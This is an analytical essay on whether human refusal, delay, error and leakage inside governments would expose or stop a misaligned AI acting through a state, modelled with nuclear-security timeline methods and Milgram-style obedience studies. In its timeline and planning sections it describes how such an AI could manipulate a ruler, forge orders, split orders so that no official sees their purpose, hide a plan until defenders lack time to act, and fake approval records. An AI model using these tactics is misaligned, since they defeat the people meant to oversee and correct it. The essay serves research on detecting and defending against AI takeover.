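# Refusal versus friction: whether disobedience, delay, error or leaks in human-run states would give warning of a misaligned AI

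## Refusal, delay, error and leakage: what the four words mean

Refusal and friction both hinder the misuse of power in a state run by people. Refusal happens when an official knowingly and openly declines to carry out an order. Friction is the delay, error and leakage that arise without anyone deciding to resist. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and an AI takeover happens when such a system gains lasting control of a state or of humanity's future. If a misaligned AI acted through a government, the people in that government might stop it, or at least cause someone to notice in time. How much they would help depends on whether the protection comes from refusal or friction, and on how much of the government's work people still do.

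### One order in one ministry

In an invented case, the office of a head of government orders the interior ministry to freeze the bank accounts and cancel the passports of 400 judges, journalists and opposition politicians. The law requires a court ruling for each person, and no court has issued one. The order goes from the minister's private office to the legal department for a signature, then to a registry that looks up identity numbers, then to a mail room that sends notices to the banks and the passport office.

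Refusal means openly declining to carry out an order. For example, the head of a ministry's legal department reads an order from the minister, sees that it is unlawful and sends it back with a note that she will not sign. The minister now has to persuade her, replace her or drop the plan, and whichever he chooses, several people in the ministry have learned that something is wrong.

Suppose instead that she signs without reading closely. The order still loses time, because her deputy must countersign and is away until Wednesday, and the registry handles requests in one batch a week. Delay here means the time an order loses in queues, sign-offs, travel and handovers. It can happen without anyone in the chain objecting or knowing what the list is for.

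Error means faulty execution, such as wrong records, misread orders, missing equipment or botched timing. At the registry, a clerk confuses similar names, and thirty of the notices concern the wrong people. One of them is a retired general, who telephones the ministry to ask why his card has stopped working. Error can expose an operation or help conceal it. The general's call may expose this one, but the same clerk could as easily have lost the only document proving who gave the order.

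Leakage is information about an operation reaching people outside it, through gossip, carelessness or deliberate disclosure. A woman in the ministry's mail room complains at dinner about staying late to fill envelopes, and mentions some of the names on them. She has not worked out what she was posting, but her brother-in-law, who works for a newspaper, does. A witness is a person who sees enough of an operation to recognise and report it, and he is the first one outside the ministry.

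Whether any of this saves the 400 depends on timing. Suppose the ministry could finish in two days without queues, but the queues stretch the work to nine. The newspaper prints its story on the fifth day, and lawyers for the opposition read it. Detection time is the time from the start of an operation until someone able to act against it learns of it, which here is five days. Response time runs from detection until the operation stops. A court needs three days to suspend the order, so the operation stops on the eighth day, one day before it would have finished. The time window is the part of the operation during which discovery still leaves enough time to stop it, which here is the first six days. Without queues, the operation would have ended three days before the lawyers heard of it. Timeline models generalize this calculation, but courts have queues too, so friction slows the people who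 respond as well as the people who carry out the order.

### How a misaligned AI could come to depend on officials

A misaligned AI could reach the ministry by at least two routes. One is to steer the ruler, for instance as an adviser whose briefings he trusts, so that he gives the order himself and believes in it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari described this route in the SpotMedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators* and argued that dictatorships are the easier target. He said that an AI that had learned to manipulate the US president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, while in an authoritarian system it would have to manipulate only one paranoid individual. This is his judgement, not a finding, and it covers only the top of the state, although an autocrat's orders also pass through clerks, drivers and soldiers.

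The other route is to issue orders in the ruler's name. An AI system that drafts his correspondence and has access to his electronic signature could send the ministry an order he has never seen. An official who telephones the ruler to confirm the order will expose the forgery. A rule that officials must call back before acting would therefore give strong protection against forgery, but almost no protection against manipulation, because a ruler whom the AI has persuaded to give an order will repeat it more firmly.

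Either way, people must then carry out the order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use advanced AI to seize a country, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers for force, civil servants for administration and a broad workforce for the economy. That reliance spreads power through a society. AI systems that surpass the best human experts and are loyal to one person could take over the work and end the reliance. The report is mainly about human conspirators, but a misaligned AI would depend on people in the same way for as long as it had to act through them. The argument is about loyalty, so it bears on refusal. It doesn't cover delay, error or leakage, because an official who would never refuse an order still goes on leave, misreads lists and talks about work at dinner.

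Governments are unlikely to replace everyone at once. Under partial automation, software performs some steps of a government process and people perform the rest. In the invented ministry, a program might match the names and generate the notices while the legal department still signs. That would eliminate the clerk's mistake and the late evening in the mail room, but a program can make its own mistakes and repeat them 400 times. Rulers also have a reason to automate that is unrelated to coups, since friction slows everyday work and rarely protects anyone. Harari pointed out in the SpotMedia interview that officials at the centre of the Soviet Union could not analyse all the information that reached them, and that AI might do their work better.

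Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that a human who uses AI to seize power may also make it easy for the AI to seize power for itself. He was giving his own views in a comment on an online post that presented the Forethought report. He reasoned that the coup leader has to trust AI systems to carry out the seizure and cannot easily use people to control them, because most people oppose what he is doing, so very little would stop the systems if they were misaligned.

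Finnveden was replying to a suggestion that a human takeover might be the lesser evil because it would end the race to build AI and so prevent an AI takeover. He thought the trade was worse than it looked. He argued that if the AI systems hand power back to the coup leader, that is evidence that alignment was going fairly well, and an AI takeover was then improbable anyway. A human takeover would therefore mostly replace the outcome in which nobody takes over. Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI might keep the human leader while he was useful and discard him later. Finnveden largely agreed, and asked whether a state should count as under human rule if its AI systems were almost certain to end up in control. If takeover means lasting control, it is hard to see why the leader's belief that he is in charge should matter.

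The step about supervision is the most open to doubt, because a coup leader might keep a small crew of loyal engineers, and they might be enough to watch the systems. The comment is only a few sentences long and doesn't settle this. But the leader still faces a real difficulty, because the officials he must bypass to avoid refusal are also the people best placed to notice that the AI has started to work for itself.

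### Three tests

The four protections differ in whether they require someone to understand the order, whether they take courage, and whether the person who gave the order can see them happening.

| | Someone must understand the order | Takes courage | The person giving the order can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes, at once |
| Delay | No | No | Yes, and can plan for it |
| Error | No | No | Often only when results come back |
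| Leakage by gossip or carelessness | Only the listener | No | Rarely before the story is out |

To prevent refusal, a capable planner would try to keep officials from understanding the order. An AI that drafted the order to the ministry could split it, so that the registry receives a routine request for identity numbers, the banks receive notices in the usual form, and no single official holds a document that looks unlawful. Officials would then see no reason to refuse. Splitting the order would not remove delay, and it may add some, because each extra piece is another handover.

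Refusal takes courage, and rulers can make it more dangerous. They can dismiss, transfer or arrest the first person who refuses, to deter the others. Threats don't shorten a delay caused by a weekly batch schedule, although a ruler who knows about the batch can have it rescheduled.

An order-giver who can see an obstacle can work around it, by finding a more pliable lawyer or starting a week earlier, and he can't do that with gossip he hasn't heard. Visibility also helps, though, because everyone who witnesses an open refusal gets a warning. Nobody learns anything from a late file, so delay gives time but the warning has to come from somewhere else.

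### Slow-walking, waiting periods and whistleblowing

Conduct does not always fit one row of the table. Slow-walking, for example, is deliberate obstruction disguised as ordinary delay or error. The Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, gave instructions for it in the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944), written for people in enemy and occupied countries. William Donovan, the agency's director, had parts of the manual declassified and spread by pamphlet, by radio and in person, according to the CIA's *The Art of Simple Sabotage* (2019).

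Much of the manual concerns sand in machinery and nails in tyres, but one chapter is for offices. It advises managers to demand written orders, to misunderstand them, to have three people approve what one could approve, and to refer matters to committees of at least five. It tells office workers to misfile essential documents, hold up the mail until the next collection and confuse similar names, as the registry clerk in the invented ministry did by accident. A telegraph clerk could change one letter and send "miximum", an error that causes delay because the recipient has to ask which word the sender meant.

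The method works because deliberate delays and errors look like ordinary ones. The Office of Strategic Services observed that the "human element" causes accidents and delays even in normal times, and told saboteurs to learn which mistakes were usual in their trade and make more of them. It advised them to prefer acts for which many people could be responsible, and otherwise to have an excuse ready and apologise profusely. Slow-walking therefore becomes riskier as an office gets faster. If software has cut a ministry's usual wait from a week to an hour, an official who takes a week stands out.

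On the three tests, slow-walking falls between refusal and delay. The official has to understand whom he is working against, though not necessarily the purpose of each order. He needs some courage, but less than the lawyer who returns the file unsigned. The person who gave the order sees that the work is late but cannot tell why. The agency doubted that people would take to this readily. It called purposeful stupidity "contrary to human nature" and wanted each saboteur to feel part of a large unseen group. It also doubted that anyone could control such acts closely or concentrate them on chosen targets, so this kind of obstruction may well not happen when it would matter. The manual is a set of instructions, and although it asserts that simple sabotage was going on throughout Europe, it does not measure what the sabotage achieved.

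Legislators create some delays deliberately. Notice periods, quorums, consent by a second chamber and review by a court all hold up an order, and the clerk who applies them doesn't need to recognize that the order is wrong or have the courage to resist it. Louis Brandeis defended this principle in his dissent in *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require the Senate's consent before a president dismissed a postmaster. He wrote that the separation of powers was meant to save the people from autocracy through "the inevitable friction incident to the distribution of the governmental powers".

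His friction is broader than the kind in the ministry's mail room because it includes open conflict, such as a Senate deliberately withholding its consent, which is closer to refusal. The Congressional Research Service's *Separating Power* (2014) notes that the Court has repeatedly cited the passage, although it comes from a dissent. It also quotes Justice Felix Frankfurter's remark that citizens can challenge the American government in court and delay it "at least long enough to consider and adjudicate the challenge". Frankfurter was describing time to respond that the constitution itself provides.

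A 2026 ruling shows that the law can weaken refusal while leaving required delays in place. On 29 June the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from being dismissed at will by the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that the decision will reach dozens of similar bodies and says that it may have implications for civil service tenure, which the Court left undecided. An official whom the president can dismiss at will risks more by refusing. The same report notes, however, that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American agencies make regulations and decide cases. The waiting periods in those rules therefore remain, but anyone who plans to evade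 them knows about them in advance. If a ruler orders an official to skip one, insisting on it becomes refusal and takes the same courage.

Whistleblowing is deliberate disclosure by an insider who believes that the operation is wrong. Like refusal, it takes understanding and courage, but it works as leakage. The order goes forward, the official may even continue to carry out his part, and the person who gave the order often learns of the disclosure from the news. Because the whistleblower has decided to resist, his act isn't friction, although it has the same effect as the talk at dinner. It can give a much better warning than that talk, because the head of the legal department could hand over the order itself and explain which law it broke, whereas the woman in the mail room could pass on only a few names and a complaint about overtime. Forethought lists the loss of such people among the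 dangers of AI, since a leader whose AI systems designed his weapons would need no human workers who might blow the whistle.

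## When delay leaves time to respond: a timeline model

In the invented ministry, a court stopped the order one day before it would have finished, and only because queues had stretched two days of work to nine. Engineers who guard nuclear sites similarly compare the time an intruder still needs with the time guards need to reach him. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) turned this comparison into a method called the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. It was developed at Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. The user enters one sequence of actions, with the obstacles and alarms along it, and gets the probability that guards can interrupt the intruder before he finishes.

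A locked door and a slow registry both delay an adversary. The timeline model is useful for thinking about governments because it shows when the delay helps anyone.

### Three sensors and a four-minute response

The IAEA, the international agency for nuclear energy, says in its design handbook that detection begins when a sensor trips or an employee reports something suspicious, and ends when someone has checked the alarm or report and judged it genuine. Delay slows the intruder, and response means interrupting and then overpowering him.

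Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, worked through a saboteur's route into a building. He needs two minutes to get through the fence, two to cross open ground, three to break the outer door, half a minute for a corridor, three for an inner door and six seconds to reach the component he wants to destroy, for a total of 10.6 minutes. A camera has a 0.3 probability of detecting him about halfway across the open ground. The sensors on the two doors each have a 0.97 probability of detecting him, but only after he has broken through. An alarm reaches the guards with probability 0.9, and they take about four minutes to arrive.

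When the saboteur passes the camera, he still needs 7.6 minutes, so guards alerted then have time to spare. After the outer door he needs 3.6 minutes, slightly less than the guards do, and an alarm from the inner door leaves them six seconds. The principle of timely detection is that the alarm must come while the intruder still needs more time than the guards. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a Sandia National Laboratories training course, defines the critical detection point as the route's last detector that meets this condition. On the saboteur's route that is the camera, by far the worst of the three detectors.

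The course teaches a simplified version of the method that treats all times as fixed. The probability of interruption is then the probability that some detector notices the intruder at or before the critical detection point. EASI lets the times vary around their averages, so guards responding to an alarm at the outer door have a probability of about 0.13 of arriving in time, even though they are 0.4 minutes too late on average.

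For a route with several alarms, let P(A₁) be the probability that detector 1 raises an alarm and the guards receive it, and P(R₁) the probability that they then arrive in time, and so on for detectors 2 and 3. The probability of interruption is

P(I) = P(A₁)P(R₁) + [1 − P(A₁)]P(A₂)P(R₂) + [1 − P(A₁)][1 − P(A₂)]P(A₃)P(R₃) + …

Each term is the chance that every earlier detector failed, multiplied by the chance that the next one works and the guards arrive in time. For the saboteur, the camera contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, the outer door contributes 0.73 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.08, and the inner door contributes almost nothing. The total is 0.35.

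Bennett and Sasser then changed one input at a time. A camera with a detection probability of 0.8 raises the result to 0.75, and cutting the guards' response time from four minutes to two raises it to 0.91. Without the camera, the result would be only 0.11, even with the two excellent door sensors.

If a stronger fence held the saboteur for 20 minutes instead of two, the result would still be 0.35, because he would spend the extra time where nobody could see him. Three extra minutes at the inner door would raise it to about 0.91 by the same formula, as much as halving the guards' response time would. The IAEA handbook likewise warns that only delay after the first detection helps the response, and NNSA's *PPS Design* (2025), training material from the American nuclear security agency, still lists "delay after detection" as a principle.

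### Witnesses who may speak on any day

Some alarms in a government are of this fixed kind. Suppose that a misaligned AI, working through a ruler's office, wants to move the state's payment system to an agency that it controls. Six officials must sign in turn, and each takes five days, so the transfer takes 30 days. The only outsider who sees the papers is an auditor, who gets a copy after the third signature. He learns of the plan on day 15 and has 15 days left to respond. If the first three signatures took twice as long, he would get his copy on day 30 and the transfer would finish on day 45, so he would still have 15 days.

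People who handle the papers are different from a camera or a scheduled audit, because they may talk on any day. Suppose that n people understand the plan from the start, and that each has the same small probability r of reporting it on any given day to someone who can act. One person keeps quiet for a day with probability 1 − r, which for small r is almost exactly exp(−r). The same person keeps quiet for w days with probability exp(−rw), and all n people do so with probability exp(−nrw). The probability that at least one report comes in time is therefore

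P = 1 − exp(−nrw)

where w is the time window, meaning the length of the operation minus the response time, or zero if the response takes longer than the operation.

Suppose 60 people know of the transfer from day 0, and a court needs ten days to suspend it after receiving a report. Let r be 0.001, an invented rate at which each person would talk about once in a thousand days. The window is 20 days, nrw is 1.2, and P is 0.70. If only ten people know, P falls to 0.18.

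Doubling the time for the first three signatures did not help the auditor, but now it lengthens the window to 35 days and raises P to 0.88. This is because the 60 people know about the plan for 15 more days, and any of them could mention it.

This depends on their knowing from day 0. If ten people join at each signature instead, the ones who join on days 20 and 25 come too late to help. P depends on the number of witness-days before the window closes, which drops from 1,200 to 500, so P drops to 0.39. Early delay helps in proportion to the number of people who understand what they are seeing while it lasts, so 15 extra days at the first signature would raise P only to 0.48. The same delay at the last signature would raise it to 0.74, because by then everyone who will ever know already does.

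### Refusal and repeated steps in the same operation

The chance that someone refuses depends on how many people have to agree, not on the length of the window. If each of the six signatories independently refuses with probability 0.1, the probability that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47. With one signatory, it is 0.10. These probabilities are the same whether a signature takes five days or five minutes, provided that each official reads the document. The length of the window does matter for reporting, which depends on how many people know and for how long.

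In the model, an error means that a step has to be repeated. Suppose that each attempt at a step has a 0.2 probability of failing, because of a wrong form or a missing annex. A step then takes 1.25 attempts on average, and the expected duration rises from 30 days to 37.5. The probability of a timely report rises from 0.70 to 0.79. Putting the average duration into the formula would give 0.81, which is slightly too high, because running some days over the average adds less to the probability than running the same number of days under it takes away.

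### If the assumptions fail

Bennett warned that his method was only as useful as the user's choice of sequences and data. Engineers can get data on locked doors by breaking into them, but nobody has timed a misaligned AI taking over a payment system. The result is also very sensitive to the reporting rate. If each of the 60 witnesses talks roughly once in ten thousand days, P is 0.11, and if each talks once in a hundred days, P is practically 1. Only the record of secrets that governments tried to keep can narrow that range.

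The formula also treats the witnesses as independent, although colleagues have the same boss and often the same mood. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the ruler has frightened everyone into silence, and that otherwise each person talks at twice the usual rate. The average rate is still 0.001, but P falls from 0.70 to 0.45. Sixty people who all keep quiet for the same reason give little more protection than one. Refusal is weakened in the same way. If six signatories all follow the most senior one, the probability that any of them refuses is 0.10, not 0.47. Dependence can also raise the chance of refusal, if one open refusal gives the others courage.

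The figure of 0.47 also assumes that a refusal stops the transfer permanently. But a ruler who can replace officials can keep doing so until one complies, so a refusal only delays the transfer. If each refusal adds five days and every replacement is as likely to refuse as the predecessor, the transfer takes 33.3 days on average instead of 30. The probability of a timely report rises only from 0.70 to 0.75, not counting anything the dismissed officials reveal.

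A more basic doubt is whether each extra day makes a report more likely. It probably does for gossip, since every dinner is another opportunity to talk. But an official with a conscience may decide whether to report an order when he first reads it. If he says nothing then, he may never speak, however long the delay.

An operation may also continue after it is interrupted. Sandia National Laboratories' course multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralization, the chance that the guards overpower the intruder once they reach him. If the probability of interruption is 0.70 and the ruler obeys the court with probability 0.5, the probability of ending the operation is 0.35. According to the course slides, multiplying two separately modelled figures is discredited, and analysts in practice simulate a whole attack instead. A ruler who has already defied one court will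 probably defy the next, so a government's figures would also be hard to model separately.

Finally, the example has only one route. IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) measures a site's protection by the route with the lowest probability of interruption, since an intruder may choose it. Suppose an emergency procedure allowed the same transfer with three signatures and 20 witnesses. It would take 15 days, the window would be five days, and P would be about 0.10. That would also be the state's level of protection, however long the normal procedure took and however many people witnessed it.

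### Automating one signature after another

Now suppose software takes over the signatures one at a time and completes each instantly, while the court still needs ten days. Reporting and refusal do not decline in the same way.

| Signatures automated | Days the transfer takes | Timely report, 60 witnesses remain | Timely report, ten witnesses fewer per automated signature | At least one refusal |
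|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The chance of a refusal falls with each signature that is automated, but is still 0.10 when one human signatory remains. The chance of a timely report falls to zero by the fourth automated signature, when two people still sign. The transfer then takes ten days and so does the court, so even a witness who reports it on the first day is too late. A government that had automated two signatures and noticed no harm could lose most of its remaining protection by automating the next two.

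With five signatures automated, the transfer still takes five days because one person takes five days to sign, and faster software would not change that. Whether the steps happen one after another or at the same time, the operation takes at least as long as its slowest human step.

That minimum protects people only if it is longer than the response time. The five days that remain in the example are too few for a court that needs ten. If the one remaining step were instead a 30-day public notice required by law, automating the other five would cut the transfer from 55 days to 30, and the window would still be 20 days. With 60 witnesses P would be 0.70, as in the original example, and with ten it would be 0.18. A long mandatory wait can preserve the time to respond even when software does everything else, but it can't replace the people who would have noticed something during it. An adversary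 could also see which single step to get waived.

Several automated signatures may also share one weakness. Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, studied sites where computer networks run the locks and sensors. They assumed that an intruder who takes over a network can cancel every detector and barrier it controls, and in one of their two methods they calculated total protection as

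1 − (1 − physical protection) × (1 − network protection)

where each kind of protection is a probability of stopping him. If physical protection is zero, total protection equals network protection. A ministry with five automated signatures and a slow court is in that position as far as friction is concerned. Everything depends on keeping the adversary out of the software, apart from the one official who might still refuse, and a misaligned AI that already runs the software has nothing to break into. Gordon and Wyss chose their input values arbitrarily in order to study the method, so their numbers say nothing about how secure real networks are. Their assumption of total control may also be too strong for a ministry that keeps paper copies or compares its records with the bank's.

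The damage can extend to the alarms. The IAEA's 2025 guidance recommends testing what happens when hackers feed false data to the room where guards watch the cameras. The equivalent in a ministry would be a screen that shows six valid approvals when nobody has approved anything. An official who checked the screen would find nothing wrong and might reassure a colleague who had been about to report a problem.

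### Friction that slows the defenders

*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) uses separate timelines to show three reasons guards can arrive too late: the alarm comes late, the obstacles cause too little delay, or the response is slow. A court's queues are friction that slows the response. If the court in the original example needs 25 days instead of ten, the window shrinks from 20 days to five and P falls from 0.70 to 0.26, even though the six signatures take just as long and the 60 witnesses are just as likely to talk.

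If everyone slows down equally, the defenders gain. With every step twice as long, the transfer takes 60 days, the court takes 20 and P rises to 0.91. With every step ten times faster, the transfer takes three days, the court takes one and P is only 0.11, even though the court is as quick relative to the ministry as before. P falls because witnesses who talk at a fixed rate per day have fewer days in which to talk. This would not affect a detector like the camera that watches for the saboteur, since EASI gives it the same chance of spotting him whatever the speed of the guards. Automating the courts along with the ministries would therefore help, but it would not restore the original protection unless witnesses also reported faster or someone added alarms that don't depend on time.

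Defenders also lose time deciding whether to believe a warning, and sometimes they dismiss it. A rumour about the payment system is only the beginning of detection in the IAEA's sense, because a journalist still has to find a document and a judge has to accept it as genuine. The delay belongs in the response time. The chance that a report is believed works like the 0.9 probability that an alarm reaches the guards in Bennett and Sasser. If only half of all reports convince anybody, the effective reporting rate halves and P falls from 0.70 to 0.45. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014) extended EASI by treating the probability that an alarm is passed on as uncertain, because human error can prevent it. That uncertainty is likely to be larger for a clerk's story about a payment system than for a light on a control panel.

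In another set of training slides, Sandia National Laboratories lists four ways to improve the odds: detect the intrusion earlier, make the adversary's task longer, assess alarms faster and respond faster. Only the second adds delay. If the court could suspend the transfer in two days instead of ten, P would be 0.81 in the 30-day version. In the five-day version, where P was zero, it would be 0.16 with 60 witnesses and 0.03 with ten. A faster court makes it possible again to respond in time, but P remains low in the five-day version because the protection relied heavily on the number of days and people.

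The timescale matters too. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the operation and the response to it both took hours, so an institution that needed ten days to act would have been too late.

### A planner who knows the schedule

The six signatures don't hinder an adversary who starts 30 days early unless somebody notices him in the meantime, and he has some influence over whether anyone does.

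An intruder at a nuclear site who knows the critical detection point has to stay hidden only until he passes it, because any later alarm comes too late. The planner of the payment transfer can do the same by presenting the papers as a routine reorganization for the first 20 days and revealing their purpose only when the last ten days begin. Even if sixty people then learn the truth and all report it at once, the court will still be too late. The operation still takes the full 30 days, but P is zero. An AI has an advantage here if it can wait months without growing impatient, and if it drafts the papers itself.

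This works only if nobody needs to understand the plan early. If the ten people in one office have to know its purpose from day 0 to do their work, P is 0.18 again. How far an adversary can get by hiding the purpose depends on the task. Moving a payment system, for example, is probably easier to disguise than moving troops.

Knowing the route may help an attacker less than being able to weaken the defences along it. In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath ran 100,000 simulated attacks on a hypothetical research institute for each combination of the intruder's strategy and an insider's help. The average probability that guards interrupted the intruder was 0.86 when he chose his path at random and 0.83 when he knew the layout, the protections and the critical detection point. For the informed intruder, it fell to 0.81 when an insider disabled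 a detector, 0.77 when the insider removed an obstacle instead, and 0.73 when the insider did both. Knowledge alone may have helped so little because the institute was well guarded on every path, and a government with one neglected emergency procedure could fare much worse.

An AI system working inside a ministry is more like an insider than an intruder. Sandia National Laboratories' course describes insiders as having some mix of knowledge, access and authority that lets them bypass parts of the protection. A system that manages the ministry's calendar could shorten a queue, route a file around a careful deputy or schedule the last ten days for the court's summer recess. The recess would lengthen the response time without creating any suspicious documents.

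Random error is harder to schedule around. With a failure probability of 0.2 at each step, there is only a 26 per cent chance that all six signatures go through at the first attempt, and a 20 per cent chance that the transfer takes 45 days or more. If the planner reveals the purpose ten days before the end, the probability that at least one of the last two signatures has to be repeated is 0.36, and each repetition gives the witnesses five days more than he planned. Averaged over all outcomes, P rises from zero to 0.12. He can reduce P to about 0.01 by revealing the purpose just before the last signature. But then people have to carry out the first five steps without knowing the purpose, which may cause more mistakes.

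Site designers deliberately add randomness. The IAEA handbook suggests random patrols and searches, and keeping details of the protections confidential, so that an intruder can't work out a safe timetable in advance. It also says that deterrence is hard to measure, and that the absence of attacks on a site doesn't prove that the site deters them. A ministry could similarly phone the ruler about a few randomly chosen orders, or send auditors on dates that aren't in any calendar. The random selection would have to happen outside any system the AI can read.

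A planner can reduce the risk of gossip only by limiting how many people know the plan and for how long. At the invented rate of one report per thousand witness-days, he could keep the risk to one per cent by allowing about ten witness-days before the window closes, such as two people who understand the plan for five days each.

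## Experiments on disobeying, cheating on orders and reporting them

The timeline model used invented rates at which officials refuse orders and witnesses report them. Nobody has measured these rates in a government facing an AI takeover, but psychologists have measured something similar in laboratories by giving people an improper order and recording what they do. Some of their experiments also distinguish between openly refusing the order, pretending to obey it, and reporting it to someone else.

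### Shocks ordered in person and by telephone

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram told residents of New Haven that they were helping with a study of memory at Yale University. Each participant read word pairs to a "learner" and was told to give him a stronger electric shock after every mistake. The generator described by Milgram (1963) had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but he grunted at 75 volts, demanded to leave at 150, screamed at 285 and soon after that fell silent. When a participant hesitated, an experimenter in the room told him that the experiment required him to continue.

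Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that 25 of the first 40 participants continued to 450 volts. Psychiatrists he consulted had predicted that about one person in a thousand would.

Milgram later had the experimenter leave the room after the first instructions and give his orders by telephone. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collected the results of all 23 versions of the experiment. Nine of 40 participants went to 450 volts when the experimenter telephoned, compared with 26 of 40 in a version where he stayed. When he left recorded instructions instead of telephoning, 15 of 40 did, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction is clearer, because the experimenter's distance was one of eight factors that reliably affected obedience in the paper's combined analysis of 21 versions, with 740 participants.

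Some participants disobeyed secretly while the experimenter was out of the room. They kept giving shocks, but much weaker ones than he had ordered, as Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* also recounts. A few assured him by telephone that they were raising the voltage while they repeatedly pressed the lowest switch. The 31 people who did not reach 450 volts therefore include both those who openly refused and those who pretended to obey, and Milgram wrote only that "several" pretended.

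With the experimenter in the room, participants who thought the shocks were wrong did something similar on a smaller scale, pressing the switch as briefly as they could. One later said that he had "asserted" his humanity. Milgram judged that this was easier for them than defiance. It protected the learner a little but didn't alert anyone. An official who quietly weakens an order likewise reduces the harm without telling any court or newspaper, and the ruler may believe that all is going to plan.

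People can pretend to obey only if the person giving the orders cannot see what they do. Milgram's experimenter, giving orders by telephone, could not see which voltage participants chose, but software that logs every keystroke in a ministry could show a ruler which officials had not carried out their orders. Automation could therefore remove this kind of resistance even where people keep their jobs.

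### Colleagues, friends and people further from the harm

Refusal spread easily in Milgram's laboratory. In one version, the participant worked beside two actors who posed as fellow teachers and defied the experimenter, and 36 of 40 participants then refused too. When the actors urged the participant to obey instead, 29 of 40 went to the end, hardly more than the 25 who did so alone, because most people were already complying.

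In the timeline model, six signatories who all copied the most senior one gave less protection than six independent ones. Milgram's result shows that copying can also help if somebody refuses first and the others see it. An AI that messages each official separately and never mentions the previous official's objection would keep them from learning that anyone had refused.

Distance from the harm, by contrast, increased obedience. When the participant only read out the word pairs and somebody else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued to the highest shock. They told Milgram that the man at the switch was responsible. The registry clerk in the invented ministry is in a similar position, because he looks up identity numbers but freezes no accounts himself. But when the learner was a friend or relative, only three of 20 participants obeyed to the end. An official who finds a neighbour on the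 list of 400 may react very differently from one who sees only names.

According to Milgram, the experimenter could often get a disobedient participant to resume by coming back into the room. A ruler might have the same effect by visiting the ministry. A misaligned AI without a human representative could not visit anyone, but it could still persuade the ruler to go.

### Did the participants believe in the shocks?

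The main criticism of the data is that many participants may have realised the shocks were fake. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions, participants who fully believed they were hurting the learner gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. In an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded immediately after the sessions, most of the obedient participants justified continuing by saying they had not believed the learner was really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019).

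If that is right, 25 in 40 overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger on request. But people described their beliefs only after they had acted, and someone who has just pressed the 450-volt switch has a strong reason to say he never took the shocks seriously. Many participants were also visibly distressed. One man asked the experimenter what would happen if the learner was dead, and then continued to the end. His question is hard to explain if he thought the shocks were staged.

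Murata's figures probably reflect both real doubt and later excuses. Either way, people resist more when they are sure that an order does harm, so an AI planning a takeover will meet less resistance if it keeps them unsure.

Later experiments give a mixed picture of how common obedience is. The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's work in 2006 with careful screening and lower voltages, so he tested only the beginning of Milgram's scale. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* quotes his finding that obedience was "only slightly lower" than in the 1960s. In *Defying Unjust Authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) replaced the shocks with 15 increasingly hostile remarks that the participant had to make to another person, and only 30 per cent obeyed throughout. The obedience rate found with one design therefore can't be assumed to hold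 for another.

### A mailbox in the next room

Milgram's participants had no obvious place to report the experimenter. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) provided one in *To defy or not to defy*, which makes their experiment unusually useful for separating refusal from disclosure.

The participants were 149 students at the VU University in Amsterdam. A formally dressed experimenter asked each of them for the names of a few fellow students. He then said that he and an Italian colleague had isolated six people in Rome, who could not see or hear anything. All six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on to avoid losing their data. He said he now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive.

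The experimenter asked the participant to write a statement persuading the named students to take part. It had to be enthusiastic, use at least two words from a list such as "exciting" and "superb", and leave out the ill effects. He also hinted at paid work of the same kind later. The participant had three minutes alone to think, then went to another room, which held a computer, a mailbox and forms from the university's research committee. The committee was still deciding whether to approve the study, and anyone who thought the research unethical could put a form in the mailbox anonymously. The experimenter stayed away for seven minutes.

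The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do and what an average student at their university would do.

| | What 149 students did | What 138 others predicted for themselves | What the 138 predicted for an average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed and did not report | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused and did not report | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
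| Reported to the committee | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

The gap between how people are predicted to act and how they do act is very large, and it is larger for obeying than for reporting. Officials' promises in a survey to refuse or expose unlawful orders would therefore be poor evidence that they will.

The 9.4 per cent who reported were 14 people. Five had refused to write the statement, and nine had written it and then posted a form. The experimenter saw 26 people refuse and 123 comply. Refusers were more likely to report, at five in 26 against nine in 123, but most reports came from people who had seemed obedient to him, because there were far more of them.

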